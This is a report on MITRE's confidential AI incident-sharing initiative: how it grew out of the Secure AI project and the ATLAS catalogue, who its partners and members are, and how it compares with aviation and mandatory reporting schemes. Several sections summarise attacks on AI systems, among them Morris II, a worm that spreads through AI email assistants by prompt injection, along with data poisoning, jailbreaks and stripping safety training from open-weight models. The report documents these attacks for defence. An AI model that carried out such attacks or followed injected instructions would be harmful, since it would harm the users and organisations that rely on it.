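# MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative: its launch in October 2024, its founding partners and its membership since

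## Background: MITRE, its research consortium and the project that began in June 2024

The AI Incident Sharing initiative lets organisations report attacks on AI systems, and accidents involving them, to MITRE in confidence and receive anonymised reports of incidents elsewhere. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, announced the initiative on 2 October 2024. It grew out of Secure AI, a research project that MITRE had begun with a group of companies in June of that year. The project drew on a consortium of organisations that jointly fund security research, and on a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems.

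MITRE operates research and development centres funded by the US federal government. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 gives its main purpose as scientific research in the public interest, for the safety and security of the country. MITRE already had experience keeping a shared record for a whole industry. It maintains the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a register of publicly known software flaws, for the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, as it noted when it announced the initiative (MITRE, 2024).

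### The Center for Threat-Informed Defense

Secure AI was not federally funded. In November 2019 MITRE had set up a foundation, MITRE Engenuity, to work with industry on problems outside its government programmes. MITRE (2019) described it as a distinct non-profit company with its own board and private funding. Its first initiative was the Center for Threat-Informed Defense ("the Center"). The name refers to planning security around how attackers behave, rather than looking for traces such as a known malicious file, which an attacker can easily change.

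Jon Baker, who co-founded the Center and later directed it, described its origin in a March 2025 talk, *Updates from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense* (Baker, 2025). He said the idea came out of three meetings with heavy users of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. These users wanted the catalogue to grow faster and were willing to help, and they saw MITRE as the body that could bring them together.

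Thirteen organisations founded the Center, according to MITRE's announcement at the time. Five came from finance (American Express, Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan Chase and US Bank), and the others were Microsoft, Fujitsu, Siemens, AttackIQ, Red Canary, Booz Allen Hamilton, HCA Healthcare and Cyber Threat Alliance. Seven of the thirteen (AttackIQ, Booz Allen Hamilton, Citi, Fujitsu, HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft) were also among the initiative's sixteen founding partners, which MITRE named as collaborators on Secure AI at the launch in 2024.

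Members pay for the Center's research and take part in it. They propose projects, choose which ones to join and split the cost, so each project has its own set of backers. Members see the results first, and the Center then publishes them for anyone to use free of charge. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2024 Impact Report* (2024), more than 750 researchers from 46 organisations had taken part in the Center's work in its first five years, and the Center had released 40 projects. In April 2024 the Center said it had 38 members, so not all 46 organisations belonged at the same time.

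Membership comes in three classes, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense sets out on its membership page:

- **Research partners** are the top tier. They contribute significant resources and help to steer the research programme, and each has a seat on the Advisory Council, where senior executives discuss long-range plans.
- **Research sponsors** make up the largest class. They contribute expertise, staff and resources to the research.
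- **Non-profit participants** join by invitation only. They speak for defenders at large and spread the results, and the Center may invite them into particular projects.

Benefits vary by membership class. For example, a research partner receives 16 accounts on the Center's private collaboration platform, a research sponsor eight and a non-profit participant three. Founders sit on the Advisory Council whatever their class, including Booz Allen Hamilton, a research sponsor, and Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit participant. Government bodies cannot join, since the Center describes its membership as non-governmental.

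MITRE Engenuity still operated the Center when the initiative launched, according to MITRE's release of 2 October 2024. The Center's report on 2024, which has a 2025 copyright date, lists MITRE itself as the operator. The slides that Liaghati and Baker (2024) used for a webinar in December 2024 still have a MITRE Engenuity, LLC copyright line. By 7 March 2025, Baker's new slides had a copyright line for The MITRE Corporation, and Engenuity's name remained only on slides he had reused. The handover therefore probably took place in the winter of 2024–25, although copyright lines are indirect evidence and do not give an exact date. The Center kept its three classes of membership after the change. They appear again in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* (2025), which describes the Center as "a non-profit research and development consortium operated by MITRE".

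### ATT&CK and ATLAS

ATT&CK is MITRE's public knowledge base of what attackers do when they target ordinary computer networks. It sorts their behaviour by purpose, called a tactic, and by method, called a technique. For example, Initial Access is the tactic of gaining a first foothold in a network. Phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, is one technique for doing this.

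ATT&CK gives defenders a shared vocabulary. Two companies that describe their break-ins in its terms can tell whether they faced the same kind of attacker. The terms also help defenders predict an attacker's next step. In an account of one of its other tools, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of an attacker known to follow phishing with process injection (running hostile code inside a legitimate program). A defender who finds the phishing can then look for the process injection. US government agencies, including the FBI, use ATT&CK in their public warnings about attacks.

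ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) applies the same scheme to AI. According to Livesay (2023), in *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities*, MITRE and Microsoft launched it in 2020, and by November 2023 it held more than fifty tactics and techniques. It covers AI-enabled systems, MITRE's term for any system with an AI component, including the software and data around the model. These systems have the weaknesses of ordinary software and some that come from the model. For example, an attacker can sometimes query a model to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data, without breaking into anything.

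Some entries in ATLAS closely resemble entries in ATT&CK. Both include the tactic Resource Development, in which an attacker gathers the means for a later attack. The techniques ATLAS lists under it include Acquire Infrastructure: Domains, which means obtaining internet domains. An attacker targeting AI could acquire a lapsed domain from which developers still download training images, and so control which images their models learn from at that address.

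ATLAS also contains case studies, each of which follows a single attack from start to finish. Liaghati, who leads ATLAS at MITRE, and Baker presented one in their webinar. Two people in China wanted to get into a local government's tax system, which checked its users' identities by facial recognition. They went about it in four steps:

1. They altered a cheap mobile phone so that it would present a fake video feed.
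2. They took photographs of real users from the black market and made crude videos from them, in which a head turned and the eyes and mouth opened and closed.
3. With the videos and the victims' personal details they registered accounts, and the recognition system accepted them.
4. Through a shell company they then sent invoices to supposed clients, and stole $77 million from the Shanghai tax authority.

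The attackers succeeded by controlling the recognition model's input, so they didn't need to touch the model itself. A company that had secured only its servers would have missed this, and case studies are meant to pass on that kind of lesson.

Among the case studies, Liaghati and Baker distinguish incidents, in which a real adversary attacked, from exercises, in which researchers or a friendly "red team" showed that an attack would work. One of the exercises is Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants by making them copy its instructions into their automatic replies.

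### Public case studies and confidential reports

Anyone can read a case study in ATLAS, and many name the target or the product at fault. An organisation reporting to the AI Incident Sharing initiative instead shares its report with MITRE under a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE stores it in a protected database. MITRE can then remove anything that would identify the source and pass the rest to a group of trusted organisations, or combine many reports to look for trends. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) presents new case studies for the public and protected data for the trusted group as separate products of the same project.

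Confidential reporting can capture incidents that a public catalogue tends to miss or receive late. A company that has just lost customer data through a flaw it has not yet repaired has strong reasons to keep quiet, and confidentiality removes some of them. However, outsiders cannot check or even count confidential reports, whereas anyone can dispute a published case study.

The initiative also differs from ATLAS in scope, because it accepts accidents as well as attacks. ATLAS records what adversaries do, so a failure that no adversary caused has no obvious place there.

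### From informal sharing to Secure AI

In its October 2024 release, MITRE says that the initiative "builds on two years of incident sharing collaboration" among users of ATLAS, which would mean that sharing began in about autumn 2022. The claim is hard to assess because the release does not name the participating organisations or give a number of incidents. There was at least one submission before the launch, since MITRE (2023) mentioned in a November 2023 fact sheet that the attack on the tax authority had been submitted to ATLAS. The number of possible contributors was also fairly large. By December 2024, Liaghati and Baker counted more than 150 organisations as engaged in ATLAS, about ten times the number that paid for or joined Secure AI.

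On 6 November 2023 MITRE (2023) announced that it and Microsoft had added a focus on generative AI to ATLAS, with new case studies on the weaknesses of systems built around large language models such as ChatGPT and Bard. Livesay reported at the time that MITRE justified the update by the rapid growth in the number and variety of ways to attack such systems, and the equally rapid adoption of them by companies and consumers. To keep up, ATLAS needed a steady supply of new cases, probably more than two organisations could see alone.

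Secure AI brought in more. The Center started the project on 11 June 2024 and called it its most collaborative to date. Its director of research and development, Suneel Sundar, introduced it to the public five weeks later. Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, gave it four aims:

1. to expand ATLAS "through incident sharing metrics and mechanisms";
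2. to add case studies on systems that matter to industry, including generative AI;
3. to describe new mitigations, meaning countermeasures, on the basis of documented incidents;
4. to bring the tactics and techniques in ATLAS into line with the current version of ATT&CK.

All four aims served ATLAS. The first included incident sharing as a way to add incidents to the public catalogue. The July post gave incident sharing only half a line and did not mention a confidential scheme with its own name and membership, although this part of the project became MITRE's headline in October.

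The version of the post on the website of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists fifteen participants, from communications, finance, healthcare and technology:

- AttackIQ
- BedRock Systems
- Booz Allen Hamilton
- CATO Networks
- Citigroup
- CrowdStrike
- FS-ISAC, through which financial firms exchange information about threats
- Fujitsu
- HCA Healthcare
- HiddenLayer
- Intel
- JPMorgan Chase Bank
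- Microsoft
- Standard Chartered
- Verizon Business

Fourteen of these names also appear among the sixteen founding partners in MITRE's October release. The exception is BedRock Systems. The October list has BlueRock in the same position, probably the same company under a new name. The sixteenth partner, the Cloud Security Alliance, is not on the July list.

Sundar closed by inviting more companies to join with expertise and funding, and separately asked for "data contributors who can share AI incident data and insights". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v1.0* page has one heading for participants that fund the research, another for non-profit participants, and an open invitation to anyone with incident data. Companies could therefore report incidents without joining the Center or paying, and funders did not have to report any.

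## The launch in autumn 2024: what MITRE released and why

The first version of the reporting website went live in September 2024. Colter and colleagues described it in a technical post on 30 September, and MITRE publicly announced the initiative on 2 October, less than four months after Secure AI began.

MITRE released an update to ATLAS at the same time. Liaghati and Baker list four new case studies, eleven techniques and five mitigations. Some of the techniques are steps in a single attack. An attacker notices that a chatbot recommends a nonexistent software package to programmers who ask it for help, publishes a malicious package under that name and waits for programmers to install it.

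### From the web form to the data receivers

A report goes through four steps:

1. Someone fills in the form on the public website, which is open to anyone.
2. MITRE stores the report in its protected database, under the data-sharing agreement.
3. MITRE passes an anonymised version to the data receivers, its group of trusted organisations.
4. MITRE considers the submitter's organisation for membership of that group.

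The scheme is confidential rather than fully anonymous. Data receivers don't learn who sent a report, but MITRE needs to know the sender's identity to make an agreement with it and consider it for membership.

In its release, MITRE promised only to consider organisations for membership if they submitted a report, and it gave no criteria for admission. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* described the arrangement more simply, as submitting information "in exchange for membership". Organisations did not need to have suffered an attack to contribute. In their December 2024 webinar, Liaghati and Baker also invited reports of successful red-team exercises.

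At that point MITRE seems to have made more progress on collecting reports than on deciding what to send out. Liaghati and Baker were still looking for beta testers for the submission system and asking organisations what information they would like to receive. They also showed a design for a dashboard that would display trends across many incidents, on a slide labelled "Notional Dashboard Concept".

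### What MITRE wanted to know

Colter and colleagues based the report format on STIX 2.1, a standard machine-readable format for exchanging information about cyber threats. STIX breaks an attack down into objects, such as an attacker, a piece of malicious software and a victim, and records the links between them. Security software can read a collection of these objects, called a "bundle", without anyone retyping a written account, and an analyst can search many reports for the same method of attack.

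The project also converted the ATLAS matrix to STIX 2.1 and combined it with ATT&CK data. In principle, a report can then point to the exact ATLAS technique an attacker used and to any ATT&CK techniques that came before it.

Colter and colleagues name four kinds of information that help others defend themselves: the AI artifacts involved (such as models and datasets), the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. One of the new public case studies, ShadowRay, shows what each could contain. It concerns Ray, software that spreads AI workloads across many machines. Ray's Jobs API, through which users submit work, did not check whether the sender had permission.

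| Kind of information | What the public record of ShadowRay contains |
|---|---|
| AI artifacts | AI workloads running in production on Ray |
| Affected system and users | Groups of machines running Ray with the open interface; their owners lost passwords, private keys, database credentials and computing time |
| Attacker | Unknown; over seven months, ran jobs on other people's machines, stole data and mined cryptocurrency |
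| Detection | Security scans left the flaw out, because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or an intended feature; the company Oligo Security described the attacks |

The table is only an illustration, because ShadowRay is a published case and there is no evidence that any of its victims reported it through the initiative. A victim's report could fill some of the gaps, such as what first made its staff suspicious. It might also improve the rough estimates of the damage. Colter and colleagues put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion, while Liaghati and Baker put the financial impact at over $1 billion as of March 2024.

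The four kinds suit attacks better than accidents. If a fault in a company's AI system causes it to delete customer records, there is no attacker to describe, and the most useful information is probably what the system was supposed to do. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) made a related criticism in *Position*, after interviewing experts and drawing up their own reporting format. They called MITRE's initiative a suitable approach, but wanted more detail on a system's intended purpose, supply chain and existing security measures. In the ShadowRay case, details of existing security would show which precautions had failed. However, every extra question makes a report more work to write, and MITRE chose a short form.

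### The stated motives

In the release, Douglas Robbins, a vice-president at MITRE Labs, argued that "standardized and rapid information sharing" would let the whole community improve its defences. Standardisation makes reports comparable, and speed matters because attackers reuse methods that work. The ShadowRay attacks went on for seven months, and an early warning from one victim could have helped the others.

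Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE had seen a growing need for data on how people attack AI systems "in the wild". Each organisation sees only its own incidents, but with data from many others, it could work out which risks to deal with first.

The public record was thin. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and weaknesses as they stood in June 2024. Most relied on research papers and news stories. Only one drew on anonymous reports, and it had 32 incidents. Bieringer and colleagues also thought that security incidents involving AI were not yet widespread, which they saw as a good reason to start collecting them early. The thin record therefore doesn't prove that companies were hiding attacks.

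Liaghati's explanation for the gap was partly fear for reputation. Anonymity, she said, would let organisations share incidents without that worry.

MITRE also pointed to two schemes it already ran. One was its register of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE (2024) said had grown from 321 records in 1999 to more than 240,000. CVE shows that MITRE can run a large shared register for a long time, but a CVE record describes a flaw in a product, whereas an incident report describes what happened to a particular organisation.

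That difference matters more for AI than for ordinary software. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the weaknesses of AI models are often well known, but it is unclear whether anyone exploits them in practice. The flaw behind ShadowRay had a CVE number, but security scans missed it because its status was disputed. Reports of actual thefts would have made that dispute much less important.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

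The other scheme was Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which is a closer model because it handles confidential data. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched it with the industry in October 2007. Airlines hand over safety data, and MITRE combines it and looks for hazards that no single airline could see. The *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013) describes MITRE as a "trusted data steward" that keeps the data confidential and calculates the combined results. NBAA, the US business aviation association, says that MITRE's position as a third party reassures operators who worry about privacy. MITRE has since taken the same approach to healthcare fraud, tax fraud and car safety.

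Seven airlines signed ASIAS agreements in 2007, and more than 220 operators have now done so, according to ASIAS. Airlines could not compare their own safety performance with an anonymised average until 2010, three years later. MITRE had only a sketch of a dashboard two months after launching the AI initiative, which was no failure by that standard.

However, much of the data in ASIAS arrives without anyone deciding to report an incident. Once an airline joins one of the programmes that feed it, the airline routinely collects digital data from its aircraft during flight. ASIAS also draws on radar, weather records and reports that the law requires. MITRE's AI initiative has no comparable sources, so each report depends on a new decision by an organisation, often just after something has gone badly wrong.

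Aviation also has a regulator, the FAA, that can promise not to punish people for what they report. The FAA was still strengthening its promises in October 2026. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes a new order that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups, to encourage voluntary reporting. MITRE can offer a data-sharing agreement, but it is not a regulator and cannot promise what regulators will do.

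The benefits of ASIAS are also harder to measure than MITRE's account suggests. MITRE says the programme is credited with "dramatically improving" commercial aviation safety, but according to ASIAS's own timeline, an industry safety team had reported an 83% fall in the rate of fatal accidents by autumn 2007, when ASIAS was only starting. ASIAS has produced more specific results. For example, its analysis of cockpit warnings about nearby terrain led the same team to adopt three safety measures in 2009.

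MITRE can warn those who receive the initiative's data, but it cannot make them change anything, so they may not act on the data. A similar failure preceded the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the available data had shown repeated close encounters there between helicopters and aeroplanes, but that the Federal Aviation Administration had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor taken corrective action in time.

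### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

A more basic objection is that voluntary schemes attract too few reports. Dixon and Frase (2024) made this case in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) seven months before MITRE's announcement. They cited hospital data from New York, where a mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary scheme received 176 reports from the state over a similar period.

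The true gap is probably smaller, because the voluntary scheme covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's category may well have been broader. But a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Dixon and Frase also mention a federal database of voluntary reports that had 103 registered providers, in a country with 6,129 hospitals. The agency that runs it warns that nobody can use it to calculate how often safety events happen. The same would apply to MITRE's database, however many reports it received. It could reveal new methods of attack, but a rise in reports might mean only that more organisations had joined.

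Voluntary reporting can work, though. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries and found the best example in aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, one of the sources that feed ASIAS, collects accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute this partly to the industry's early involvement and partly to the system being run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them to punish anyone.

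MITRE's scheme shares some of these advantages, since MITRE does not regulate the organisations that report to it and involved companies from the start. But a neutral host was not enough for the US railways. Their regulator copied the aviation system and also had NASA run it, yet only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

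Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical details, and incidents can happen in almost any industry. Wei and Heim's study leaves out attacks on AI systems, so it applies more directly to the accidents that MITRE wants to hear about. Attacks may be easier to report than accidents because the victim can blame someone else, but they may also be harder to report because doing so can reveal a weakness that others could exploit.

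Mandatory schemes have their own problems. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies then left such thefts unreported even when the thieves had also taken the key. Mandates also usually cover only serious harm, leaving out near misses from which an industry can learn much. For these reasons, both studies support voluntary reporting alongside legal requirements. Dixon and Frase also propose a third channel, for the public.

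To address the shortage of reports, MITRE promised to keep submitters anonymous to the data receivers, required them to fill in only a few fields and offered them data in return.

Anonymity protects reporters' reputations better than it protects them from legal risk. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly name fear of liability as a main reason for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. The offer of data is worth little until other organisations have contributed, so the first to report have the least to gain. MITRE could partly get round this by starting with companies that already had an interest in the project, as it did with the sixteen founding partners, though none of them had to report anything.

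### The House bill of September 2024

On 20 September 2024, while MITRE was preparing its announcement, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced a bill on AI incidents. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have updated its National Vulnerability Database, which builds on CVE, to include weaknesses in AI systems. NIST would also have brought together companies, researchers and agencies to consider whether voluntary tracking of AI incidents was worth the cost, and reported to Congress within three years. The bill would not have required anyone to report an incident or given NIST new enforcement powers.

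The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 September. Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) quoted Obernolte as promising to fight for a full House vote later that year. Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE was "excited" about the bill because it would capture more data on vulnerabilities. She did not see it as a rival and thought there were enough problems for everybody to work on "different pieces". That was a fair description, since NIST would only have studied incident tracking, while MITRE was already inviting reports.

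Obernolte did not get the vote he wanted. LegiList's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists the committee's approval as the last action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Ross and Beyer, joined by Representative Jeff Hurd, tried again in June 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it that month with no votes against. The new bill goes further on flaws by having NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would let NIST have a university or research institution develop or maintain the database, so an organisation such as MITRE might be able to do that work. For incidents, however, the bill again provides only for talks about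 a possible voluntary system.

A competing bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain AI developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the bill as covering the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no action after its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Because the bill is aimed at developers, it would not require banks and hospitals, which are among the organisations MITRE wanted reports from, to report attacks on AI systems they had only bought.

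## The founding partners: who they were and what they contributed

MITRE named sixteen organisations in its release of 2 October 2024 as collaborators on Secure AI. By sector, they were:

- Finance: the banks Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered, and FS-ISAC, the non-profit threat-sharing body for financial firms.
- Security products: AttackIQ, which sells tests of whether a company's defences work; BlueRock, a security software company; Cato Networks, which sells networking and security as a single cloud service; CrowdStrike, which detects and investigates break-ins; and HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models.
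- Technology and communications: Fujitsu, Intel, Microsoft and Verizon Business, the part of the US telephone company that serves other companies.
- Healthcare: HCA Healthcare, which runs hospitals.
- Consulting: Booz Allen Hamilton, which works mainly for the US government.
- Cloud computing: the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It has since launched a separate non-profit for AI security, the CSAI Foundation.

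### Fifteen or sixteen

Accounts from the time disagree about the number of founding partners. In a post on 30 September, Colter and colleagues named fifteen partners and left out the Cloud Security Alliance, which was on MITRE's list two days later. The Alliance may have joined late, or they may have overlooked it.

MITRE's release says that the Center worked with "more than 15 companies", but that total includes two non-profits, the Cloud Security Alliance and FS-ISAC. Without them there were fourteen. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Announces AI Incident Sharing Project* refers to "the 15 organizations" but lists sixteen. The Center later used the higher figure, with Sundar (2025) writing in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* that sixteen of its member organisations had supported the 2024 project.

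On 31 October 2024, Cato Networks (2024) announced that it had "joined" the initiative, although the Center had listed it as a participant in Secure AI since July. The announcement was probably late publicity for work already under way. In it, Jon Baker of the Center praises Cato's expertise in AI but mentions no new role. "Joined" could also have meant that Cato had become a data receiver, but Cato describes that group only in MITRE's general terms and does not claim to belong to it.

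MITRE had named the sixteen organisations as collaborators on Secure AI, the research project, but Cato called them collaborators on the AI Incident Sharing initiative. Readers of Cato's version could easily mistake the list for the initiative's membership.

### What it meant to be a partner

An organisation can back the project, submit incidents or receive data. MITRE's list covers only the backers.

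| Role | How an organisation takes it on | What the 2024 sources show about the sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Backer | Contributes money, staff or expertise to Secure AI | MITRE names all sixteen |
| Submitter | Reports an incident to MITRE, normally through the public website | MITRE does not say that any of them did; CrowdStrike says it gave the project incident information |
| Data receiver | Applies by submitting an incident, and MITRE decides whether to admit it | MITRE names no data receivers |

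One organisation can have all three roles. A bank could help pay for the research, report an attack on its own chatbot and read anonymised reports from other banks, or it could only help pay for the research. The backers also contributed in different ways. The Center lists funders and non-profits separately, so FS-ISAC and the Cloud Security Alliance probably gave expertise rather than money.

MITRE's wording makes the roles easy to confuse. Its release calls the data receivers "trusted contributors", which could equally describe a company that had paid for the project. The release does not suggest that the sixteen became data receivers automatically.

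CrowdStrike comes closest to saying that it submitted incidents. In its account of the project, it writes that it provided expertise and "anonymized information about incidents observed in real-world adversarial attacks". It does not say how many incidents there were, whose systems were attacked or whether the information went into MITRE's protected database. Because CrowdStrike investigates break-ins for its customers, the attacks may well have been on their systems.

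CrowdStrike's account also has some mistakes. It calls the Center "publicly funded", although members pay for its research, and it describes the flaw behind ShadowRay as previously unknown, although people had already been arguing over whether it was a flaw. The account is still fair evidence that one partner shared incident data with the project, but much weaker evidence that any partner used the new reporting website.

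Seven of the sixteen were also founders of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. According to Help Net Security's *MITRE Engenuity Center for Threat-Informed Defense improves cyber defense at scale*, AttackIQ, HCA Healthcare and JPMorgan Chase began in 2019 as research partners, and Booz Allen Hamilton, Citigroup, Fujitsu and Microsoft as research sponsors. Citigroup and Microsoft had become research partners by the time the Center published its report on 2024.

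The partners had a lot of influence at the Center. At the time of that report, nine of the fourteen members of its Advisory Council came from partner organisations: the seven founders, CrowdStrike and Verizon Business. Most of the partners also stayed with the project. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thanked ten of the sixteen among the contributors in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

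### What individual partners contributed

Colter and colleagues connect five partners with particular pieces of work. Four of these concern methods of attack:

- Booz Allen Hamilton collected material on membership inference, the technique of finding out whether a record was in a model's training data. In one example, researchers recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training data from ChatGPT for $200 in query costs. They then used membership inference to separate what the model had memorised from what it had made up. Some of the recovered data identified real people.
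- Standard Chartered helped to identify a risk with models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are open to anyone to alter. An attacker can remove the safety training from such a model and then use it for harmful purposes, such as help with a cyberattack.
- Verizon drew attention to a social media user who regularly demonstrates "jailbreaks", meaning prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, on the latest models.
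- HiddenLayer's researchers hid ransomware, a type of malicious software that locks up a victim's files, inside a freely available image-recognition model. The ransomware ran automatically.

Intel contributed to the defensive side by stressing the value of logging. This means recording who uses a model and its files, and what they ask the model, so that staff can notice an attack and limit the damage.

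Verizon's example came from public posts, Booz Allen Hamilton's from existing research and HiddenLayer's from an experiment. None was an attack that the partner itself had suffered. ATLAS already had entries for membership inference and jailbreaking, so the examples of those two illustrated known techniques. These examples are useful in a public catalogue, but the partners could have supplied them without a confidential reporting scheme.

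Colter and colleagues also say that existing work by FS-ISAC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology informed one of the countermeasures. They do not credit the other ten partners individually, though those partners may still have done a good deal. Liaghati and Baker, for example, single out Microsoft and CrowdStrike, along with Intel and Verizon, as joint developers of recent work on ATLAS. Others may have come mainly to learn. John Walsh, a vice-president at BlueRock, said in the Center's report that his company "found ourselves watching, listening and learning".

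### What the project added to ATLAS

The project's clearest public result was the October 2024 update to ATLAS. Its new case studies were ShadowRay, the Morris II worm, ChatGPT Package Hallucination and Web-Scale Data Poisoning. ChatGPT Package Hallucination covers a software package that a chatbot invents. In Web-Scale Data Poisoning, an attacker changes the content at web addresses listed in a training dataset after the people who compiled the dataset have checked it.

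At least six of the eleven new techniques match steps in these cases. Three are steps in the attack with the invented software package. Two others, acquiring internet domains and damaging the integrity of the data, fit the poisoned dataset case. The sixth is the self-copying prompt that Morris II depends on.

The other five techniques are more general. An attacker can publish a tampered model, compromise the hardware on which AI runs, obtain physical objects that confuse a model's sensors, gain access to a model to query it, or study its outputs. Colter and colleagues name only four of the eleven techniques in their post, and CrowdStrike repeats their shorter list.

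The lists of countermeasures differ too. Colter and colleagues and Liaghati and Baker each give five, with four in common:

- model alignment, which means training a model to follow safety and content policies;
- guidelines, which are controls between a user's input and the model that steer it towards acceptable answers;
- an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models, datasets and other components in a system;
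- the logging that Intel recommended.

Colter and colleagues add guardrails, which limit what a model can output. Liaghati and Baker instead add dataset provenance, which means tracking where training data came from and how it has changed. The project therefore seems to have worked on six countermeasures in all.

Several of these measures address attacks in the same update. Records of a dataset's origin can help a developer notice that the images behind a list of web addresses have changed, and a company can use a bill of materials to check whether it uses a model that someone has tampered with. Alignment helps less against the attack Standard Chartered described, because an attacker who controls the weights can undo the alignment.

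### Why they joined, and what they sell

In public, the partners mostly cited the common good as their reason for taking part. Tom Bonner, vice-president of research at HiddenLayer, called shared knowledge bases such as ATLAS essential for protecting AI systems and their supply chains. Etay Maor, Cato's chief security strategist, argued that AI was among the areas most exposed to attack and that protecting it required public-private partnerships. CrowdStrike wrote that its responsibility went beyond protecting its own customers.

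Some of the Center's founders gave more practical reasons for being members, though they were speaking about the Center as a whole, not Secure AI. DeKovan Lewis of JPMorgan Chase said in the Center's report that the research was far more valuable than anything the bank could have done alone. Karthik Selvaraj of Microsoft said that membership let the company educate other defenders and give them tools.

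Membership can also help companies sell products. In the same report, Carla Rodriguez of Intel called another of the Center's projects, which matched hardware security features to the attacks they counter, "a priority for Intel's commercial product launch". She valued the chance to have the Center and other companies validate the results independently. Security teams respect MITRE, so a vendor can gain from having its technology described in MITRE's terms.

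HiddenLayer probably had the most direct commercial interest in Secure AI, since securing AI models is its whole business. Two of its investors are the venture capital arms of Microsoft and Booz Allen Hamilton, both partners in the project. For the other security companies, AI was one market among several. AttackIQ (2019) described itself as a vendor of "continuous security validation", or constant testing of defences, and its co-founder Stephan Chenette said the company believed in doing this with ATT&CK. CrowdStrike's article about Secure AI ends with links to the company's AI assistant and a free trial of its antivirus software.

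A company that sells protection against a threat gains when a respected catalogue draws attention to that threat. This doesn't make the threat less real, and other researchers can check whether a model file can carry hidden ransomware, whatever HiddenLayer sells. Security companies' interests are more likely to affect which threats ATLAS covers first. The banks and HCA Healthcare, which mostly buy security products, had a reason to push for coverage of the threats they faced. But security companies monitor many customers, so they are likely to see attacks that a single bank or hospital would miss.

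### The absence of leading AI developers

The sixteen did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which all develop leading AI models. None of the four was on the Center's lists of July and September 2024 either. Microsoft, which builds its own models and sells access to OpenAI's, was the closest the project had to a leading developer.

Model developers can also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. The Forum says it has had a mandate to set up secure information-sharing since it was founded. Its scheme covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Microsoft is a member of the Forum as well as a participant in MITRE's initiative.

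The gap limited what the partners could learn from one another. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model can see attacks on its own chatbot, but the model's developer may be able to see the same attack across many customers. ChatGPT appears in one of the four new case studies and in Booz Allen Hamilton's example, but OpenAI had no named part in the project. However, MITRE's list covers backers, so any of the four developers could have submitted incidents or become a data receiver without appearing on it.

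## Membership and use from 2025 to December 2026

The Center announced a second phase of Secure AI in May 2025 and completed it with the April 2026 updates to ATLAS. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter thanked sixteen organisations for contributing to it. MITRE had also named sixteen in October 2024, but six of the names were different.

| Sector | On both lists | October 2024 only | May 2026 only |
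|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered | FS-ISAC | Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank |
| Security products and services | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike | BlueRock, Cato Networks, HiddenLayer | Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
| Technology, communications and industry | Fujitsu, Microsoft, Verizon Business | Intel | Siemens |
| Healthcare | HCA Healthcare | – | – |
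| Consulting | Booz Allen Hamilton | – | Sopra Steria |
| Cloud computing | – | Cloud Security Alliance | – |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

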